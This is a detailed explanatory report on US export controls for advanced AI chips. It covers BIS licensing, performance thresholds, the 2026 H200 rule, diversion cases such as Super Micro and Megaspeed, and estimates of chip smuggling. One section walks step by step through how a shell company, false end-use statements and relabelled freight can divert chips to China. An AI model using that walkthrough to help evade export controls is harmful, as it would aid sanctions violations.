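# US export controls on advanced AI chips: who decides, how chips are tracked, and how remote access is restricted

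## What US chip export controls cover and how a licence works

The United States restricts which foreign companies may obtain its most capable AI chips, the processors used to train and run large AI models. A company needs a licence to ship these chips to China or to a Chinese-owned business in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses and polices exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, issues the licences. BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and sets out its requirements in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, followed by its rival AMD.

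The controls date from 7 October 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that revised them a year later, explains their purpose. BIS wanted to slow China's military modernisation and surveillance. It argued that advanced chips contribute to the development of weapons of mass destruction and other advanced weapons, partly because AI models trained on those chips can improve the weapons' design and use. BIS also said it did not want to undercut American technological leadership or interfere unduly with trade, and much of the rule-writing since then has involved disagreement over what to do when those aims conflict.

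### Which goods and movements the rules reach

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has jurisdiction over items that are "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. According to the bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, this covers everything physically in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign-made goods that contain American parts or depend on American technology. An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. Whether a seller needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Lawyers call a licence requirement based on the item's intended use an end-use control.

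The regulations distinguish three kinds of movement. If a server maker ships a rack of AI chips from California to a data centre in Malaysia, that is an export. If the Malaysian owner later sends the rack on to Shenzhen, that is a re-export, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Reexport* defines as a shipment from one foreign country to another. If the owner instead sells the rack to a second Malaysian company, that is an in-country transfer, which the bureau's *Transfer (in-country)* defines as a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country. Any of the three can need a licence, so the controls still apply after the first sale. A stopover does not change the destination, so the bureau treats a rack that only passes through Singapore on its way to Shenzhen as an export to China.

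Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but has them made by TSMC in Taiwan, so a finished chip could go to China without entering the United States. BIS controls such chips through the foreign direct product rule. The rule applies to a foreign-made chip if the chip is on BIS's list of advanced computing items and is the "direct product" of specified American technology or software. It also applies if the chip comes from a factory whose major equipment is a product of such technology. Leading chip factories all use American tools and design software, so the rule covers almost any advanced chip they make, whoever designed it.

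### How the rules measure a chip

BIS sorts controlled goods into numbered categories. Category 3A090 covers advanced chips, and 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain them. Entries ending in ".z" cover products, such as encryption equipment, that contain one of these chips but that BIS lists elsewhere for other reasons.

What puts a chip into 3A090 is mainly its total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

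TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and most of a neural network's computation consists of these operations. The formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2 because chip makers' datasheets count the multiplication and the addition separately, so "2 × MacTOPS" is normally the figure on the datasheet. Bit length is the size in bits of the numbers being multiplied. A chip's score is the sum of its processing units' scores, and if the chip supports several number formats, the format with the highest score counts.

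Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800 in the version with the fastest links. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second for that version, but the figure assumes sparsity, a technique that skips part of the arithmetic when enough of the numbers are zero. The speed without sparsity is half as high, according to a note on the datasheet from Nvidia (2024). BIS counts only this lower speed, about 1,979 trillion operations a second, which is multiplied by 8 bits to give the TPP. The result is the same at 16 bits, because the chip does half as many operations on numbers twice as long. The formula includes bit length so that a maker cannot lower a chip's score by quoting its speed in a different format.

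The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800, and the H100's TPP is 3.3 times that. BIS also controls chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their "performance density", meaning TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. Without this test, a buyer could assemble the same computing power from many small, efficient chips that each stayed under 4,800. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the H100 and its successor, the H200, at almost ten times the control threshold, which fits the 1,600 figure rather than 4,800. A second band, 3A090.b, covers somewhat weaker data-centre chips. Chips below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres fall outside both bands.

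A factory cannot rely on a customer's word alone for these numbers. Since January 2025, BIS has required chip manufacturers and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a, the stricter band, and to rebut that presumption before they ship the chip. They can rebut it with either a datasheet from a chip designer that BIS has approved or authorised, or an attestation from the manufacturer or an approved packaging company that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

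TPP describes one chip, but AI developers use thousands at a time, so it is a limited measure of what a buyer gains. The Institute for Progress argues that single-chip figures matter little where buyers can network chips into clusters of whatever size they need, and that performance per dollar is a better guide. Nvidia also designed the H20, a downgraded relative of the H100, to fall below the thresholds, and the US government later required a licence for that chip as well.

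### Who needs a licence, and how BIS reviews the application

An exporter that needs a licence can still sell the chips if BIS approves its application, and the chance of approval depends on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant can show why the case is exceptional, and most sellers do not apply. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the licence unless it finds a reason to refuse. In case-by-case review, BIS starts with neither presumption. It considers the particular chip, buyer and safeguards, and can still refuse.

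The October 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for Macau and for Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. It extended the licence requirement to a wider group of countries that BIS considers risky, with a presumption of approval. Under an exception called the headquarters rule, a buyer in any country needs a licence if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS therefore presumes denial for a shipment to a Malaysian subsidiary of Tencent, the Chinese internet company, just as it would for a shipment to Tencent in Shenzhen.

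### From the 2022 rule to the guidance of May 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has often rewritten the system, and it can do so quickly because the 2018 act exempts it from the usual duty to publish a proposal and wait for comments. Most of the 2022 rule took effect immediately, and BIS took comments afterwards. Companies complained, and one commenter thought only a small group of specialists could fully understand the rule. BIS disagreed that it was so complex but did simplify the text. It defended the speed by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment.

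According to the National Law Review, BIS's October 2023 revision also dropped the original rule's criterion for interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Designers could therefore no longer take a powerful chip out of the controls by slowing its connections.

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration greatly expanded these controls with the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to export the most capable chips anywhere in the world, and it introduced Bureau of Industry and Security controls on the unpublished weights, or trained numerical parameters, of certain advanced models. It sorted countries into three tiers and exempted close allies from most restrictions. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce its new requirements in the meantime, but much of the text stayed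 in the regulations. As of April 2026 the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips still applied to goods bound for "any location worldwide".

The Commerce Department has not issued a replacement. On 26 February 2026 it sent other agencies a draft titled "AI Action Plan Implementation". According to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026), the draft would have required companies to seek US permission for virtually all exports of AI chips. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that officials had considered requiring investment in American data centres, or security guarantees, before a country could receive 200,000 chips or more. The department said it would not repeat Biden's "burdensome" framework, but people who knew the draft told Freifeld that it also looked quite burdensome. The department withdrew the draft on 13 March without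 giving a reason. A former official attributed the withdrawal to disagreement within the administration about how to reconcile AI dominance with national security.

The unfinished repeal left exporters unsure whether the headquarters rule for the most capable chips still applied, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The Diffusion Rule had moved that rule from its old place in the regulations into the new worldwide requirement, which BIS then stopped enforcing. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that the headquarters rule had applied since 17 November 2023 and still did. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), published on 17 June, confirmed that the rule also covers servers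 and other products containing the chips.

The effect of the confusion is hard to establish. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* relayed a claim that these subsidiaries had acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. BIS gave no figure. Its guidance stopped new purchases but, "until further notice", let genuine data-centre operators keep using, storing and servicing chips they already had.

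### The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips

Commerce loosened the controls on China while it was trying to replace the worldwide framework. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy Nvidia's H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, implemented this by moving such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

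To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth, which is how fast it can move data to and from its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The H200 qualifies and is well below both limits. *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*, drawing on the Institute for Progress, gives it a TPP of 15,840 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. Huawei's Ascend 910C, the best Chinese chip at the end of 2025, had a TPP of 12,032 and a bandwidth of 3,200. The H200 has almost the same TPP as the H100 because Nvidia used the same processor in both and improved the memory.

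The exporter then has to certify that it meets a list of conditions, which BIS may check. Several protect American buyers. Sales to China must not delay any order from a customer in the United States or divert factory capacity that would otherwise serve one. The total computing power of a product shipped to China and Macau also may not exceed 50% of the total shipped to American customers since that product first went on sale. BIS's summary describes this cap as a share of shipments, while the binding text uses aggregate total processing performance (TPP), but the two are equivalent for a single model. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s to American customers, it could send at most 500,000 to China and Macau.

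Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must test it there to check that the chips are no more powerful than the licence application describes. The laboratory must be US-headquartered and have no financial stake in the deal. It may test a representative sample instead of every chip.

This condition also determines the shipping route. Case-by-case review is open only to exports from the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan must first be shipped to the US, where it is subject to a 25% tariff. When Nvidia obtained its first small licence in February, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026) reported that the terms included both the inspection and the tariff.

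The remaining conditions concern the customer. Military and military-intelligence users, weapons programmes and companies on the US blacklists may not receive the chips or use them over a network. The buyer must describe its physical security and how it checks who its own customers are. If it plans to rent out computing, the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users located in, or with a parent company in, China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Belarus or Venezuela. The buyer must also promise not to pass model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users. BIS was therefore already regulating rented computing in January 2026, but only on chips sold under these licences.

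The result is a narrow opening, as the table shows.

| Transaction, under the January 2026 rule | How BIS reviews it |
|---|---|
| H200-class chip, exported from the United States to a user in China or Macau, with every certification | Case by case |
| The same chip, shipped to China from a third country | Presumption of denial |
| The same chip, for a Chinese company's subsidiary outside the D:5 countries and Macau | Presumption of denial |
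| A more powerful chip, to China | Presumption of denial |

By mid-May 2026 the US government had licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, but Nvidia had not delivered any, according to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026). AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that on 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" so far.

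The most specific figures date from August, when Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, out of as many as 100,000 that Washington had cleared each of them to buy. These figures come from two unnamed people and are not an official count, but they are consistent with Kessler's testimony. They also fit Nvidia's own forecast. Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) reported later that month that the company still expected no data-centre revenue from China. For comparison, the Institute for Progress counted 200,000 H100s and H200s in a single American installation, xAI's Colossus, in June 2025.

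By then the obstacle was the Chinese government. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes how China was admitting the chips through its own licences. China also wanted companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland so that domestic chipmakers would have a market. That preference is hard to satisfy under the American rule, which presumes denial for a Chinese company's data centre in, say, Malaysia. Chinese regulators pointed companies to Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland's customs border but is treated by BIS as part of China.

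### Three points where the system is weak

The controls have three weaknesses. First, they depend on BIS making sound decisions, and it writes the rules, issues the licences and enforces them while its department also promotes American exports. Some members of Congress and outside analysts want to move part of that power elsewhere. Second, a licence specifies where a chip is supposed to be, but BIS has few ways of knowing where it is a year after the sale. Proposals to track chips aim to give it more. Third, a Chinese developer can train a model without owning chips or bringing them into China by renting computing power from a data centre abroad. BIS moved to restrict this with an interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", in force since 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026),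 explains that the rule requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

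## How restricted chips are diverted after sale, and how many

Diversion means moving a legally exported chip to a place or user that BIS has not licensed to receive it. The first sale usually looks lawful because the chips go to a country where a local buyer needs no licence. The violation comes later, when someone sends them on to China.

### One diversion, step by step

Suppose it is mid-2025, before BIS relaxed its policy on such chips, and a Chinese company wants 512 H100s, or 64 servers with eight chips each. BIS presumes denial of a licence, so the company goes to a broker. The broker finds or sets up a company in Malaysia and puts it in a local owner's name, because a Malaysian buyer with no Chinese parent can import the servers without a licence. This leaves traces in corporate filings, and a seller who looked up the buyer's age, owners and line of business might wonder why a firm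 registered a few months earlier needs more than $10 million of servers.

The Malaysian company then places its order. Some customers buy from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Super Micro and Dell, and some from resellers, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). A few large distributors supply the resellers, which are mostly small firms around the world, so Nvidia may be several sales away from the final buyer.

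The buyer falsely tells the seller that it will use the servers in its own data centre. The rest of the scheme depends on this lie, which is also the seller's best chance to detect the scheme. BIS guidance requires sellers to inquire when a deal raises "red flags" and forbids them to avoid information on purpose. However, Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a reseller passes the chips on unless they know that the reseller intends to divert them, so they have little legal reason to look beyond their own customers.

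When the servers arrive at the Malaysian address, all the paperwork is in order. A landlord or visiting engineer might notice that nobody is plugging them in, or that the building lacks the power to run them.

A few weeks later the Malaysian company passes the servers to a second company, which hands them to a freight forwarder. American law requires a licence for this re-export, but nobody applies for one. Chinese sellers have told reporters that they work with several distributors, use shell companies overseas and relabel shipments as tea or toys, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Customs officers could catch the shipment by opening the crates. Once the chips are in China, the risk largely disappears because selling them there is legal.

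The seller's records still show the Malaysian address after the servers have gone. Someone has to visit the site to discover that they are missing, and even then the visitor can be deceived. American prosecutors allege that men affiliated with Super Micro filled a site with non-working replica servers carrying the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

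### Evidence from buyers and sellers in China

Some of the earliest evidence comes from Chinese buyers' public procurement documents. For a *New York Times* investigation published in August 2024, C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, reviewed more than 100,000 of these documents and identified 12 state-affiliated organisations that had bought restricted Nvidia chips after the controls began. Some were already on the Entity List, the US list of foreign companies and organisations to which exports need a licence, which BIS usually refuses to grant. The buyers had no obvious reason to invent the purchases, so the documents are good evidence that restricted chips reached China despite the controls, but they give little idea of how many.

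Evidence from sellers suggests larger quantities but is less reliable. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers gave their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and listings for separate cards averaged about 400, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can advertise chips they don't have, and two sellers can advertise the same chips.

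Journalists have investigated the market by talking to traders. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, collects their findings. The *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. One vendor told the *New York Times* of a single order for 2,000 chips. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July 2025, after the US government began requiring a licence for the H20.

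### What prosecutors have charged

Court cases give more detail about individual shipments. In a joint statement on 16 November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that 17 defendants had been charged in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. The table shows the American cases for which Epoch AI lists quantities, along with a related group of cases in Singapore. The sums for the three smaller American cases come from Justice Department announcements in 2025.

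| Case | Chips, as listed by Epoch AI | Sum | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro employees | About 80,000, half of them B200s | $2.5 billion | Indictment in 2026; one executive arrested |
| Hao Global, Texas | 1,776 H100s | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | Guilty plea, October 2025 |
| ALX Solutions, California | About 1,600 H100s | Tens of millions of dollars | Two people charged, August 2025 |
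| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100s, an older chip | $3.9 million in payments from China | Four people charged, November 2025 |
| Aperia and Li Ming, Singapore | About 15,600 | $390 million | First charges in February 2025, more in July 2026 |

The Super Micro case is far larger than the others, but its size is uncertain. The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers sold to one pass-through company. Prosecutors allege that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025 alone, which would be about 16,000 chips at the same average price. They also allege that that company had no capacity to store or use the servers it ordered, and that brokers moved most of them to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the servers were diverted.

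The Singapore cases concern alleged lies to the seller. Hsiao (2026), in *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case*, reports new charges against four people and four companies. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips case* (2026), the companies are three Aperia Group firms and Luxuriate Your Life, and all four are charged with false representation over servers exported to Malaysia. Prosecutors could prove those charges without showing that any chips reached China. In November 2026, Singapore charged another executive over the purchase of 917 servers. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* calls them "smuggled" in its headline, but its text describes only questionable purchases of servers that may contain Nvidia chips.

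Proven cases give a lower bound on smuggling because they leave out shipments that investigators missed or could not prove. They also lag behind events. For example, BIS had put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the pass-through company long before the indictment became public. But most quantities in the table are still allegations, and some of those chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI calls its own total of alleged cases, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, "neither a ceiling nor a floor". The only quantity in its list of diversion cases that it bases on a plea deal is Hao Global's 1,776 chips, so the courts had firmly established only a very low bound by April 2026.

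### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud-computing company founded in 2023, had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI. That hardware contained at least 136,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI. When Nvidia catalogued the servers at Megaspeed's sites, it counted the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs. The gap of about 50,000 is the main public evidence against the company.

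The missing chips may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage, in transit or at sites Nvidia did not count. Epoch AI therefore treats the number diverted as anywhere from zero to 50,000.

Rogelberg (2026), in *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*, relays a report by the technology publication *The Information* that Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, shipped at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China over two years. That is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's figure of $4.6 billion in imports. Bloomberg's figure is a minimum, so both could be right, but only if Megaspeed bought far more than Bloomberg traced or kept buying on a large scale after November 2025.

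The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, according to the joint statement, and asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

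Other governments are also investigating. *What is Megaspeed* (Ng, 2026) reports suspected false declarations linked to server purchases. On 13 November 2026, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix*, 2026). Malaysian police have been investigating alleged diversion of Nvidia chips since April 2025, but the minister who disclosed this declined to say whether they had found evidence (Malaysiakini, *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin*, 2026).

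Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has said it complies with all applicable US and local laws on shipping advanced technology, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

On 23 November 2026, after months of disagreement inside the administration, BIS moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. BIS cited a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion, but Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the agency did not state that any diversion had occurred. As of 1 December, no charges or court filings were public, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Megaspeed's large purchases and the shortfall in Nvidia's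 count are on record, but nobody has publicly established where the missing chips went.

### Nvidia's denials and Huang's testimony

Nvidia long disputed that diversion was a serious problem. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. He said that one of Nvidia's newest systems weighed nearly two tons and would not fit in a backpack. This is true of a complete rack, but the people in the cases above are accused of moving individual servers, which travel as ordinary freight.

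Huang had given up this position by December 2026. On 1 December he answered questions from House members in private. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Huang had agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. Two days later, Huang told the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee in a public hearing, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He added in his written testimony that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

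Huang's account of Megaspeed also changed. *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (Hanson, 2026) compared his written statements for the two hearings. In the first, he said that as far as he knew the company had diverted nothing to China. In the second, he wrote only that he "did not believe" it was doing so. At the Senate hearing, he said that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed and was still investigating. Megaspeed had blocked some efforts to inspect shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), so the lack of proof is weaker evidence that no smuggling took place.

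Huang's admission that smuggling happens is credible because it goes against his company's interest, but he gave no number, so it does little to show how many chips are smuggled. His assurances about Megaspeed deserve less weight because he was not impartial about this customer. He has acknowledged a personal relationship with Alice Huang, whom US officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. China denies that she was involved in espionage.

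The change of wording also matters legally, because a seller's liability depends largely on what it knew. In his Senate statement, Huang said he believed Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to customers it thought were sending them on to China or would do so. That could be true even if customers diverted a great many chips. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused him of "willful blindness". *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department letters that would show what the government had told Nvidia.

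### How many chips

Researchers have tried to estimate total smuggling, including undetected smuggling. Some count chips, while others convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could do the same amount of 8-bit arithmetic. The totals differ because a B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, counts as more than two H100s. The table uses Epoch AI's compilation.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
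|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 chips | 17,000 to 772,000 |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 663,000 H100-equivalents | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

CNAS simulated two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small quantities from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud provider as a front, buy large quantities directly from server builders or chip makers, and re-export a portion. CNAS chose a plausible range for each unknown, such as the number of fronts and the size of their orders, then ran the calculation many times with random values from those ranges. The median result was about 140,000 smuggled chips. CNAS describes the model as an extrapolation from known cases.

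Epoch AI blended two estimates. The first starts with the total from alleged diversions, reduces it to account for allegations that may be false or overstated, then increases it to account for unreported smuggling. It gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second starts with the market inside China and multiplies the number of vendors by the volume each one sells. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 vendors, most selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for chips that bypass the vendors, giving a median of 700,000.

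The range is wide mostly because of one assumption in the first method, the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI's central guess is about 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%. It had no direct evidence for this share and relied partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

A rough calculation shows how much the estimated total depends on the share of smuggling that reports cover. Epoch AI lists about 282,000 H100-equivalents of alleged diversion. Counting only three-quarters of the Super Micro chips and half of the missing Megaspeed chips, the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges, reduces that to about 190,000. Epoch AI also assumes that reporting is about 80% accurate, which leaves roughly 150,000. If those chips are a quarter of all smuggled chips, the total is about 600,000. If they are a tenth, the total is 1.5 million, and if they are 80%, it is about 190,000.

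The starting figure is also uncertain, because the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases make up almost 90% of the alleged total and neither had been tested at trial when Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026. If Megaspeed's missing chips were found in Malaysia, the same rough calculation would give a total of about 430,000 instead of 600,000.

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk built its figure on the CNAS model, and Epoch AI used parts of the same model for its second method. Epoch AI's blended range is narrower than the range from either of its methods because averaging tends to cancel out errors. But errors cancel only to the extent that they are unrelated, and both methods use some of the same news reports. Much of the gap between Epoch AI and the other two comes from the mix of chips. Epoch AI's median for the two years is 466,000 chips,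 compared with 378,000 when it adds the CNAS figure for 2024 to ChinaTalk's for 2025. The gap is wider in H100-equivalents because Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

Even the low end of Epoch AI's range is large compared with the roughly 20,000 H200s that ByteDance and Tencent had legally received by August 2026. At the median estimate, smuggled chips would make up roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China at the end of 2025, and at the high end they would make up the majority. These figures don't include the chips that Chinese companies legally rent in other countries.

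The estimates also stop at the end of 2025, and smuggling may have fallen since then. Investigators have disrupted several large operations, and the United States now licenses some H200 sales that it used to refuse. But few of those H200s have reached China, and they are no substitute for the Blackwell chips that smugglers were supplying in 2025.

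## How the Commerce Department licenses, blacklists and enforces

BIS decides which chip sales to license, which foreign companies to blacklist and which suspected smugglers to pursue. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy take part in licensing and blacklisting, and they can appeal as far as the President. But BIS starts the review period for every licence application, and a Commerce official decides when a proposed blacklisting goes to a vote. Commerce can therefore delay either process without formally refusing anything.

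### From application to licence

When an American exporter applies to sell H200s to a Chinese internet company, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews the sale case by case. The bureau's *Part 750*, as it stood in March 2026, gives BIS 90 calendar days to decide the application or refer it to the President. The 90 days start only when BIS registers the application by entering it into its processing system.

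BIS has nine days for a first check, in which it confirms that the exporter has classified the chip correctly and asks for any missing documents. It can then approve the application, announce that it intends to refuse, or send it to the other departments. Defense, State and Energy may review any application, though they can leave routine kinds to BIS. Each has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. A department that wants a refusal must cite the law and the regulation that support it. If a department misses the deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection.

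When the departments disagree, the application goes to the Operating Committee. Its chair considers the departments' recommendations and anything the exporter says in person, then decides alone. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, which the Secretary of Commerce chairs, and finally to the President. The advisory committee and the board decide by majority vote.

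| Step | Who acts | Days allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations | Defense, State, Energy | 30 | 39 |
| Decision on a disagreement | Chair of the Operating Committee | 14 | 53 |
| Appeal | Senate-confirmed official of a dissenting department | 5 | 58 |
| Vote | Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 11 | 69 |
| Appeal | Head of a dissenting department | 5 | 74 |
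| Vote | Export Administration Review Board | 11 | 85 |
| Appeal to the President | Head of a dissenting department | 5 | 90 |

The limits add up to 90 days, but a contested application can take much longer. BIS does not count the time it spends waiting for the exporter's answers, checking the foreign buyer through government channels or obtaining assurances from another government. If the buyer check takes 40 days and the exporter's answers take 20, the process can last 150 days and still meet the deadline. BIS can also return a deficient application, and the count restarts from zero when the exporter resubmits it.

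Not all the time limits are firm in practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Operating Committee (OC)* describes the chair's 14 days as an average, although the regulation makes it a maximum. An application that runs past day 90 is not automatically approved, so the exporter keeps waiting.

When BIS intends to deny a license, it sends the exporter a letter with its reasons and any changes that might make approval possible. The exporter has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its mind, the denial becomes final on the 45th day, and the exporter then has another 45 days to appeal.

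### From proposal to blacklist

If BIS suspects a foreign buyer that needs no licence, it usually cuts the buyer off by adding it to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny reports that Megaspeed's entry, for example, covers everything subject to the EAR, not just chips.

The End-User Review Committee, chaired by Commerce, decides who goes on the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* also gives seats to State, Defense, Energy and, "where appropriate", the Treasury. Adding a company takes a majority vote, while removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote. Commerce can therefore block a removal by itself, but not an addition. These rules were still in force in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a copy of the federal regulations.

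Any member can propose blacklisting a company by writing to the chair, who circulates the proposal to the others. The committee must vote within 30 days of receiving it unless all members agree to delay. A member that disagrees with the result can appeal through the same bodies that hear licence disputes. If the committee cannot reach a majority by the deadline, the matter automatically goes to the next level of review.

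Commerce can delay a listing at two main points. The 30 days run from the day the chair circulates a proposal, but the chair has no deadline for circulating it. After a vote, BIS drafts the amendment that puts the company on the list, and it has no deadline for that either. Commerce can also appeal a vote it loses, but appeals are less useful for stalling because each stage has a time limit and the other departments can see what Commerce is doing.

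### Investigators and officers abroad

BIS special agents investigate suspected violations. They depend on engineers in the bureau's licensing arm, Export Administration, to determine whether the goods needed a licence. Agents use those findings to obtain warrants and file charges. BIS can fine a company or take away its export privileges, while the Justice Department prosecutes crimes.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* reports that the bureau had about 150 criminal investigators with an average of 23 cases each, while agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations had 6 to 10. Elsewhere, the same document gives 26 cases, plus 19 leads. BIS wrote that the workload kept agents from addressing many potential violations.

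It asked for 193 more agents to bring the average caseload down to between 6 and 10 cases per agent. The full request would have raised the total to 343 agents, with about ten existing cases each, only just reaching that range.

BIS had 12 export control officers abroad, posted to ten cities including Singapore, Taipei, Hong Kong and Beijing. None was based in Malaysia, where the pass-through companies in several smuggling cases operated. BIS asked for 18 more officers. In the previous fiscal year, it had completed more than 1,440 end-use checks in 60 countries, some by agents visiting from the United States. These checks covered every kind of controlled export, so presumably far fewer involved AI chips.

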